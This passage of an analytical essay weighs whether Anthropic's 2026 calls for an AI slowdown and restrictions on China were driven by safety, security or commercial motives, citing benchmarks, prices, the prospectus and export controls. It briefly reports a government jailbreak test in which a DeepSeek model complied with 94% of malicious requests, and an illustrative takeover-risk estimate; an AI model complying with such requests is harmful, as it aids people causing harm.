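Amodei writes in a footnote to the essay that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away, so gaining time for safety is not his only reason for supporting the controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found Amodei's essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

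Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), adds a more commercial aim. In the future Anthropic prefers, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy", and Chinese AI companies "do not compete for global market share" outside a few autocracies. In the future it fears, Chinese models win customers because they are cheap and good enough. One of the paper's three recommendations is for Washington to promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies cannot gain a foothold abroad.

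Anthropic's wish for American companies to dominate AI sales in other countries is better evidence for the Global Times claim than most of what the newspaper quoted from the September essay. Neither gaining time for safety research nor having better weapons than an enemy obviously requires that dominance. Anthropic's strategic reason is that Beijing would gain influence over countries that run on Chinese AI. That is plausible, and the US government had the same export policy, but Anthropic is one of the few companies that would collect the revenue.

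Amodei seemed less interested in market share. In June he criticised treating AI as a trade policy matter in which the aim is to spread American technology around the world. He thought AI was more like nuclear weapons. He was mainly objecting to an argument for selling chips to China, so he did not contradict the May paper outright. But the two texts came out within weeks of each other and give different reasons for wanting to stay ahead.

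Anthropic also made a safety argument in the May paper, saying that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cited a US government test that used a common technique for defeating safeguards. In that test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a better reason for Anthropic to distrust Chinese developers than anything its critics found in the September essay.

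However, Anthropic wanted democracies to adopt AI faster, and it did not ask American companies to slow down. In 2023 Amodei had wanted "breathing room" so that America could regulate its own companies, but when the company used the phrase again in May 2026, it was so that democracies could write the rules for frontier AI. Readers in Beijing had little reason to see the May paper as a plan for safety.

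### What Anthropic said about slowing down

Anthropic's statements on slowing down changed much more than its statements on China. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own AI development, and promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a plan to publish safety goals and grade its own progress toward them. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. A pause would have cost it far more by the time it dropped the promise.

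Seven months before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic gave up its own commitment to stop. Of the facts in the record, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that safety was the main motive. Amodei could reply that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue, but that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment.

At the start of 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Even if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade or force them to stop. He thought only "a slight moderation" was realistic. He argued that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a "buffer", which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead.

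The rule that a slowdown should be limited by the lead was in print eight months before the September essay. Amodei had stated the basic idea in 2023 and returned to it in January 2026, before the incident, Coxon's resignation or the approach to a stock market listing that summer. This timing is evidence against the claim that he invented the argument to suit the events of September.

In June Anthropic was more open to pausing. *When AI Builds Itself* said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if reliable verification existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

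Like the Fudan analysts, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, connected the proposal with Anthropic's planned stock market listing. He thought the company wanted publicity for "an option they don't actually plan to take", Outlook Business reported. His view has some support, because Anthropic promised to act only if others did, and only with verification methods that did not exist, so the offer required nothing of it in June. But a sincere proposal would include the same conditions, because a company that stopped alone would probably just fall behind its competitors.

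Later that month, Amodei made more concrete proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He also wanted democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. But he did not ask companies to slow down in general. He said AI might one day require stricter measures, but warned against acting ahead of the evidence.

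Within three months he had changed his mind. Two events in July make his motive hard to infer. Kimi K3 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier, which gave Anthropic a new commercial worry, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which gave it a new safety worry. The incident explains the call to slow down much better, because slowing American companies is a strange way to respond to a Chinese model that is catching up. Kimi K3 could help explain why he attached so many restrictions on China.

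### Two days in July

Anthropic's response to Kimi K3 is a more direct test of the commercial explanation. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models.

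In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not address either of his main fears, because an authoritarian government could train its most dangerous model in secret and terrorists are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect US companies from competition, he added, "but that has never been my goal".

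A company mainly interested in sales had good reason to support the ban on Chinese models, or at least to say nothing. The ban would have immediately removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market, at no hidden cost to the company. Anthropic's opposition is therefore better evidence against the strong commercial claim than the revenue it lost in China.

The evidence is still not conclusive. Amodei made the statement after critics had attacked his company, and most of the American industry already opposed restrictions. Anthropic also repeated its requests for chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which could hurt the next Kimi more than an American ban would. It also wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, which some open-weight models might fail. Amodei said those tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them.

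The next day, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition that Amodei also signed. They asked for the means to slow AI development rather than a slowdown itself. The summary in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) mentions no restrictions on China.

Amodei thus backed the two policies separately, on consecutive days, about six weeks before his September essay combined them.

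### What each motive would predict

A safety motive, a national-security motive and a commercial motive lead to different expectations about the record, though they overlap a good deal.

| | Safety | National security | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Calls to slow down follow signs of danger | Chip controls come before China catches up | Restrictions follow Chinese competition |
| Costs accepted | Delays to Anthropic's own models | Lost Chinese customers | Only costs that bring a larger gain |
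| Consistency | Strict rules for American companies too | The same China policy whatever Anthropic's position | Policies that change with the company's interests |

A national-security motive best explains the timing and consistency of Anthropic's China policy. Amodei wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of adversaries' hands in 2023, when Anthropic was small and China had no comparable model, and he still wanted this in 2026, when Anthropic led the field and Chinese companies were close behind. Anthropic kept the policy through a change of administration and an open quarrel with the Pentagon. A policy driven by market conditions should have changed more.

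The Global Times claim is a weak explanation of where Anthropic's China policy came from, but a stronger one of how the policy grew. Anthropic turned against distillation after Chinese companies had begun to catch up, and wrote about world market share after their cheap models had begun to attract customers. It already supported chip controls by January 2025, but added most of the measures that directly protect its products after that.

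Safety is the hardest motive to establish from the China record alone. Amodei connected chip controls with careful development in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but in between he also argued for them on military grounds alone. His requests of American companies are better evidence of a safety motive, because they would not have helped much against China. He told the Senate that strict testing might slow his own industry, and in June 2026 he asked for the government to have the power to block models like Anthropic's.

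The costs Anthropic accepted are weaker evidence of its motives than its defenders and critics suppose. The company gave up Chinese revenue, which fits a national-security motive, but doing so also kept a useful tool from competitors. It dropped its promise to pause, which looks commercial, but a company determined to keep America ahead would have done the same. Caution can also have commercial benefits. According to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business.

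### The race as a reason to build

Anthropic's China policy began too early for Chinese competition to have been its original cause, but it could still have been self-interested, because AI companies had other ways to benefit from a race with China.

The argument is older than Anthropic. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. He planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by saying this would strengthen Chinese companies. The same year, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it could make countries less willing to cooperate and help to start one.

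In 2023, Amodei used the race for a different purpose, to justify building AI. He raised the question of why he was building it if it was so dangerous, and told the senators that part of his answer was that adversaries would have it if Americans gave it up. A founder can use that argument to justify his company long before any Chinese product competes with his. The argument also became useful in selling to the government. Anthropic introduced versions of Claude for national-security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the following month, according to Fudan University. Critics were already accusing the company of stoking fear to limit competition when Amodei published his January 2026 essay, according to The Decoder.

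Mishcon de Reya makes the sharpest version of this criticism. It argues that since Anthropic sells to the American government and military, the company evidently objects to the wrong state having powerful AI, rather than to any state having it. The firm accepts that this may be good American policy, but says "it is not a safety argument". This is a fair criticism of the military half of Amodei's case, and of most of what he wrote in October 2024 and January 2025. It is a less fair criticism of the idea of a buffer, since a company can spend longer on tests when the competitors behind it are putting it under less pressure.

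Amodei also differed from Zuckerberg in what he used the race with China to argue for. Technology companies usually mention China to argue that the government should leave them alone. Amodei argued in 2023 that restricting China would allow the government to regulate companies like his more strictly. A cynic could still say that he expected the restrictions to pass and the regulation to fail, and there is some support for this in what happened later. By January 2026 Washington had imperfect chip controls in place, while Amodei was complaining that policymakers had largely rejected even the modest regulation he wanted.

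## Do Chinese models threaten Anthropic's business?

The Global Times explanation holds only if Chinese competition was strong enough by September 2026 to worry Anthropic. By then, Chinese models scored close to Claude on some tests, cost far less and were popular with developers. But Anthropic's revenue was still growing very fast, and OpenAI was the competitor most visibly hurting the company that month.

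### How far behind the Chinese models are

Government evaluators usually measure the American lead in months. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. Across nine benchmarks in five areas, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out.

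A lag of that length matters more when models improve quickly. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can complete tasks only a quarter as long. If the best American model could finish a job that takes a person 16 hours, the best Chinese model could finish one that takes four hours.

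In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the lead look much shorter. Cross's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026) reports its score on an index that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, compiles from many tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work. Kimi K3 was three points below Claude Fable 5, at roughly a fifth of the cost. Moonshot had launched it 37 days after Fable 5. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead and had overtaken Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

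Within days, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had found a much larger gap in hacking skills. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test, ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The evaluators tested Kimi K3 on only this benchmark of 41 tasks, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability has wide error bars. The Decoder reported that the British institute had earlier estimated open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

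The choice of test questions also makes a large difference. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index, in which tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the score. Companies can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models may then score well because the answers were in the training data. On the old version, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader and two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new version it scored 46, which put it 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 behind Astra.

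That drop doesn't prove that Moonshot trained on the answers. Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long practical tasks, and K3.1 Pro may be weaker at those. A Chinese model also scored higher than a Google model on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test in which the people who maintain a software project judge whether they would accept the model's changes. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on this test and Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. But on the whole index, DeepSeek's model scored only 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

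On Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index, which compares models by date, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

| Chinese model | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months behind the frontier |
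| Kimi K3, July | Old Intelligence Index, mostly public questions | 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| Kimi K3, July | ExploitBench, hacking only | 44 percentage points behind the average of top American models |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | New Intelligence Index, mostly private questions | 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Progress Index | 93 days behind one closed American model |

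Most of these results can be true together, because a model can be nearly as good as Claude at building a web page and much worse at breaking into a network. Anthropic's sales depend more on the ordinary work that customers pay for than on hacking.

The latest Intelligence Index available on 12 September showed a Chinese model three points behind Anthropic's. The version less favourable to Chinese models came out six weeks later, so Chinese competition may have looked more threatening to Amodei than the October figures suggest.

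### What the same job costs

Artificial Analysis records what each model costs to run on the tasks in its index. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost an average of $2.11 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Song (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, reported that this was 2.8 times less than Claude Opus 5.5, which would put Claude's cost at about $5.90 per task.

The cheaper model can cost more in the end. Suppose Kimi fails on one more task in every ten than Claude does (an invented figure). The company saves about $38 on those ten tasks but has to repair one extra failure. If the repair takes an hour of a programmer's time, Claude was probably the better buy. For simple work that both models get right, Kimi is easily the better buy.

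Comparing the cost of a whole task is fairer than comparing list prices, because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and some models use far more tokens to reach an answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens during the tests, compared with 87 million for the median model.

The gap in list prices is much wider for cheaper Chinese models. About 750,000 words of output cost $50 on Claude Fable, $15 on Kimi K3 and 87 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Fortune figures in ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). DeepSeek's price is less than a fiftieth of Claude's, but DeepSeek's is also the model that CAISI placed eight months behind.

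Businesses can use different models for different parts of a job. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, estimated that building a web browser entirely with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000. Dividing the work between Cursor's own model and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the bill to $1,339. ChinaTechNews concludes that companies are keeping the expensive American models for the parts of a job that justify the price. Anthropic can therefore lose much of a customer's spending even if the customer keeps using Claude.

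Few companies can afford the hardware to run an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore offers its models through cloud companies and asks for up to 30% of the revenue, according to *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事* (Chen, 2026), a Tencent News article about Anthropic's finances. Kimi K3 went on sale on Amazon's cloud on 18 September. Anthropic depends heavily on such platforms. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that they brought in more than 40% of its annualised revenue in the second quarter.

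Prices were already falling. Chen reports that businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by early October, and that Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 20% below its predecessor. Chinese models probably contributed, but so did OpenAI, which returned to the business market in September with GPT-6 at half its earlier price.

### What 10 billion downloads count

China's state media often cite 10 billion downloads as evidence that Chinese models are popular abroad. The number comes from Wang Weiming, chief engineer of China's industry ministry, who told a press conference on 20 July that worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source language models had passed that mark, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026). People's Daily, the Global Times's parent newspaper, was still using the figure four months later in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*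 (2026). The current total is presumably higher.

The figure counts every download of a Chinese model since the companies began publishing them. It exceeds the world's population, so it cannot be a count of users. One developer may download several versions, and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. Neither People's Daily nor CCTV News' *破100亿次！中国开源模型下载量全球第一* (2026) explains how the ministry counted repeat downloads. InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its more than 470 Qwen models have been downloaded more than four billion times. If both totals count downloads the same way, Qwen accounts for about two-fifths of the Chinese total.

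In its investigation of 18 September, the Global Times cited a more useful number from Hugging Face's spring report. Chinese models had 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American models. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads of Google's open models and 227 million of Meta's over the six months in which users downloaded Qwen three billion times.

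Those figures show that people download Chinese companies' free models more than Google's or Meta's. They are little evidence of a threat to Anthropic, because nobody can download Claude. Downloads would hurt Anthropic only if people used the free models for work they would otherwise have paid Anthropic to do with Claude, and download counts don't measure that.

### Traffic and paying customers

OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models, gives a better idea of actual use. People's Daily reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led the weekly ranking for 29 weeks in a row. This is broadly consistent with Chen's article, which reports that Chinese models had led American ones for 19 weeks by mid-September. The article also cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had carried more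 than 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter every week since February, and almost half at one point mid-year. A large group of business users was therefore choosing Chinese models before Amodei wrote his essay.

Chinese models' share of revenue must be much smaller than their share of traffic, because their prices are so low. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 14 cents per million tokens of input. At that price, all 119.1 trillion tokens would bring in about $17 million. The real amount was higher, since output tokens and other Chinese models such as Kimi cost more, but Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models by changing a few lines of code, and they probably care more about price than a bank or a hospital does.

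OpenAI was the competitor that passed Anthropic in developers' spending. OpenRouter users had spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 consecutive weeks, until the week of 7 to 13 September, when Amodei published his essay.

Larger American companies were slower to leave. Ramp, which handles spending for businesses, found that 43.8% of the American companies it tracks were paying Anthropic and 39.8% were paying OpenAI. Ramp counts any company that pays Anthropic anything, so it would miss one that moved half its work to a cheaper model and kept a Claude account for the rest, or one that ran Qwen for free on its own computers.

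Some well-known American companies rely on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said its customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast, capable and cheap. Chan (2026) gives this example in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a congressional committee, and says a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups are making the same choice. He also says that keeping their models closed has made American AI companies "far more commercially successful" than Chinese ones in direct revenue.

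*The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a report by the research firm PitchBook, described Anthropic's position as fairly safe. It said that Claude Code had 54% of the market for business programming tools, and that customers had built it deeply into their software and compliance systems. PitchBook argued that switching costs persist even though a lead on benchmarks fades within months. This argument probably holds better for large companies than for the developers who moved to OpenAI in September.

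### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. Its revenue grew more than a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was almost 15 times that of the same quarter in 2025. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) gives the figures up to June, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) adds the third quarter.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
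| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. Anthropic would not have these results if it were losing its customers to cheap Chinese models.

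Growth did slow after that. Revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by 45% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz blames competition from OpenAI and others, the poor reception of several Claude models and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. He does not single out Chinese models, though the timing would fit an effect from them because Kimi K3 came out in July.

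Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 83% of its 2025 revenue came from usage charges, which fall as soon as a customer uses Claude less, and Chen quotes Anthropic's admission in its prospectus that many large customers are not bound by long-term contracts. Its costs are much harder to cut. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion of spending on computing over the next eight to ten years, while Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, puts all of Anthropic's commitments at about $800 billion. If Chinese competition pushed prices down for several years, Anthropic would still owe most of that money.

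Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash, so it is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Its shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Investors already knew about the cheap Chinese models and evidently did not expect them to ruin the business.

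### What the prospectus says about China

A company selling shares has to tell investors what might go wrong and can be sued if it leaves out something important, so Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check on its public statements. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) collects the prospectus's statements about China.

Anthropic warns that stricter AI regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, and that companies copying its models could launch cheaper products. These warnings support part of the Global Times case, because they show that Anthropic saw Chinese competition as a possible business problem. They also suggest a commercial reason for pairing a slowdown with restrictions on China, since American regulation alone could leave Anthropic worse off.

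But some of the China risks in the prospectus come from American restrictions. Anthropic says that new rules could stop it from serving customers connected with China, and that chip controls have already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world. Further changes to those controls could alter what it pays for computing. The restrictions Amodei wants could therefore cost his company money as well as protect it.

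None of this shows how worried Anthropic was. Parekh counted 94 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists among them the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei's reputation and the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers include unlikely dangers alongside likely ones in such filings, so a warning about Chinese competitors is weak evidence that Chinese competition shaped the September essay.

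The prospectus also makes the slowdown look commercially risky. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and will lose to its rivals if that fails. He adds that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. A business that depends on recursive self-improvement to get ahead has a strong financial reason to avoid limits on it.

### Are open models winning?

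Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, says China is winning with open models. Hugging Face benefits from the popularity of open models, but its download figures support his claim. If developers around the world learn to build on Qwen, many of their later products will use it too. Qwen's team says other developers have already made more than 300,000 models from it.

In the July statement that opposed banning open-weight models, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that they "strengthen competition at least for some use cases". But he also wrote that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own.

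David Feith of the Hudson Institute made the same argument to a Senate committee in June. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of shortages. Feith was arguing for tighter export controls, but the complaints came from Chinese companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their weakness to investors and customers.

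Chinese companies have less money to spend, too. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He thinks the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power alone decided the outcome, but that China is competing on efficiency and adoption instead. Chinese companies also appear to be becoming less dependent on American hardware. People's Daily reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, released a trillion-parameter model in June that it had trained and run entirely on Chinese chips.

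Delangue and Feith are mostly describing different kinds of competition. A chip shortage makes it hard for a Chinese company to train the world's best model, but it is less of an obstacle to selling a fairly good one cheaply, particularly when the weights are public and Amazon can run the model in its own data centres. Anthropic could therefore keep a technical lead and still have to cut its prices.

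### How strong the commercial motive could have been

Chinese models had done Anthropic little measurable damage by 12 September, but a company can act on damage it expects. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, which depended on profits many years away. If investors had decided that cheap open-weight models would reduce the value of those profits by even 5%, the company would have lost about $100 billion in value, more than 20 times its 2025 revenue. Anthropic could therefore have had a very strong commercial motive even though it was thriving.

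Chinese competition would have given Anthropic a stronger motive for the restrictions on chips and copying than for the slowdown. Customers pay extra for Claude because it is better, and Chen argues that Anthropic has to keep improving it to hold that price. The restrictions would help protect the price, but a slowdown would make it harder to improve Claude.

In September, OpenAI was a more urgent commercial problem for Anthropic than Chinese models were, and restrictions on China did not address it. An agreement among American companies to slow down might have helped Anthropic compete with OpenAI by limiting how fast OpenAI could improve, but it would also have hindered Anthropic's efforts to win back the developers it was losing.

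Anthropic therefore had a large financial incentive to support the restrictions on China, but may not have had one to support the slowdown. The size of the incentive does not show that it influenced Amodei.

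## Whom would the plan slow?

If only American companies slow down, their lead over China shrinks at a rate that depends on how fast Chinese companies advance. Export controls could slow that advance, so someone who cared only about safety might still ask for them.

### How a slowdown uses up a lead

The lead after a slowdown is the old lead plus whatever the United States gains on China, or minus whatever it loses:

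new lead = old lead + (US speed − Chinese speed) × time

The table uses invented speeds for illustration. It starts from an American lead of seven months, which is within the range of recent estimates, and halves the US speed for 12 months. A speed of 1 is full speed, meaning one month of progress at the 2026 pace per calendar month, so a country at half speed makes two weeks' progress in a month.

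| What China does | Chinese speed | Calculation | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going at full speed | 1 | 7 + (0.5 − 1) × 12 | 1 month |
| Also halves its speed | 0.5 | 7 + (0.5 − 0.5) × 12 | 7 months |
| Slows even more | 0.3 | 7 + (0.5 − 0.3) × 12 | 9.4 months |

American companies lose six months of progress in all three cases. In the first, China catches up two months after the table ends, which is roughly what critics feared when they called the plan a gift to China. To avoid that, the United States needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because China lacks the chips to keep going.

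Anyone who wants a long slowdown but does not want China to overtake therefore has a reason to ask for controls. A company that only wanted to protect its sales would also ask for them, so the request alone is not enough to tell whether a commercial motive lies behind it.

The second case would keep China seven months behind, even though the deal looks fair. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to bring about a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if the United States would not carry it out once China agreed. Amodei would keep the export controls in place during any talks, which gives Beijing less to gain from agreeing.

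### Keeping the lead or widening it

The third case is closest to the aim the Global Times quoted against Amodei, which was to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years. The United States could get through the year in the illustration without being overtaken if its lead stayed at seven months, so the extra 2.4 months need another justification.

Amodei's justification is that a longer lead gives companies more time to spend on safety. The numbers fit this fairly well, because a seven-month lead is too short for the extra year or two he wants, while the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's May policy paper could be enough. The general argument also predates the September essay and is not unique to Anthropic. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that "every month of lead will matter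 for safety too". He thought the danger would be greatest in a close race, because neither side could risk taking the time to be careful.

A company that uses up a month of its lead by slowing down no longer has that month. If the lead is wider after four years than it was at the start, American companies have slowed down less than Chinese ones. Suppose American companies ran at half speed for one year and at full speed for the next three. For the lead to reach 24 months, the controls would have to hold Chinese companies to an average of about 0.52 of full speed over the four years, and most of the lead gained would still be unused at the end.

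American companies have also not come close to using the lead they already have. Anthropic has offered to delay one training run by six weeks, much less than a seven-month lead would allow, so China can't be the main reason the slowdown has been so small. Competition among American companies and the lack of a law that binds them all explain it better. Some caution is reasonable, because nobody can measure the lead exactly, and a company that planned to use all seven months might find it had only four.

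Amodei and Anthropic wanted to extend the American lead before they wanted a slowdown, which also counts a little against him. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic was already asking for tighter controls to extend that lead in mid-July, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The company complained then that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Amodei's idea of spending a "buffer" on safety, however, is older than both requests.

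AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the July petition, suggests a law that would tie the pace of American AI development to China's. The government would cap the risk that each AI company may run at the level the United States could achieve without Chinese cooperation. It could loosen the cap if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. The law would require companies to slow down whenever competition with China allowed it, while Amodei's rule sets only the longest slowdown he would accept.

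In an example the group offers only as an illustration, an all-out race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this to around 40%. The example shows how someone could value the American lead highly for safety's sake and still think it is far too short.

### Have export controls slowed Chinese laboratories?

Export controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies with fewer chips. How far this has slowed their models is much harder to say.

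*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. Well over half of China's were foreign chips modified for the Chinese market, and Huawei had made the rest. The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers because American chips are faster. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one.

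Astral Codex Ten's 2025 article *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* addresses how much of this gap is due to the controls. It cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026.

| Scenario | US additions compared with China's |
|---|---|
| Controls without smuggling | 31 times as much |
| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times as much |
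| The US allows sales of advanced chips | About twice as much |

If these projections are roughly right, the controls greatly reduce the supply of chips, but smuggling offsets much of that reduction.

The effect on models looks smaller. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years, but most estimates put the actual lead well under a year. Early in 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies would keep making near-frontier models only if they could get chips on a much larger scale. They did keep making them, so they either got the chips or needed fewer than he thought.

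Anthropic answered in May that Chinese companies had found ways around the controls. The news site Tokenfeed summarizes these as smuggling, renting American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. This explanation is plausible but also convenient, because anyone who accepts it can say that the controls work if Chinese companies fall behind and need tightening if they keep up.

The CSIS analysis explains the same facts without relying on evasion. Its author, Barath Harithas, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, so national totals are the wrong measure. He thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He expected the controls to start to hurt by 2030, when training a single model would take millions of chips. If he is right, good Chinese models in 2026 are poor evidence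 that the controls have failed. But the full effect might also come too late to help with the slowdown Amodei wants now.

### The November rule on remote access

A US rule that took effect on 19 November closed, or at least narrowed, the remote-access route that Anthropic had complained about. A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Astral Codex Ten had named Singapore and Malaysia as the main smuggling routes.

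How much this slows Chinese companies depends on how heavily they relied on rented chips, which the CSIS count of China's chips excludes.

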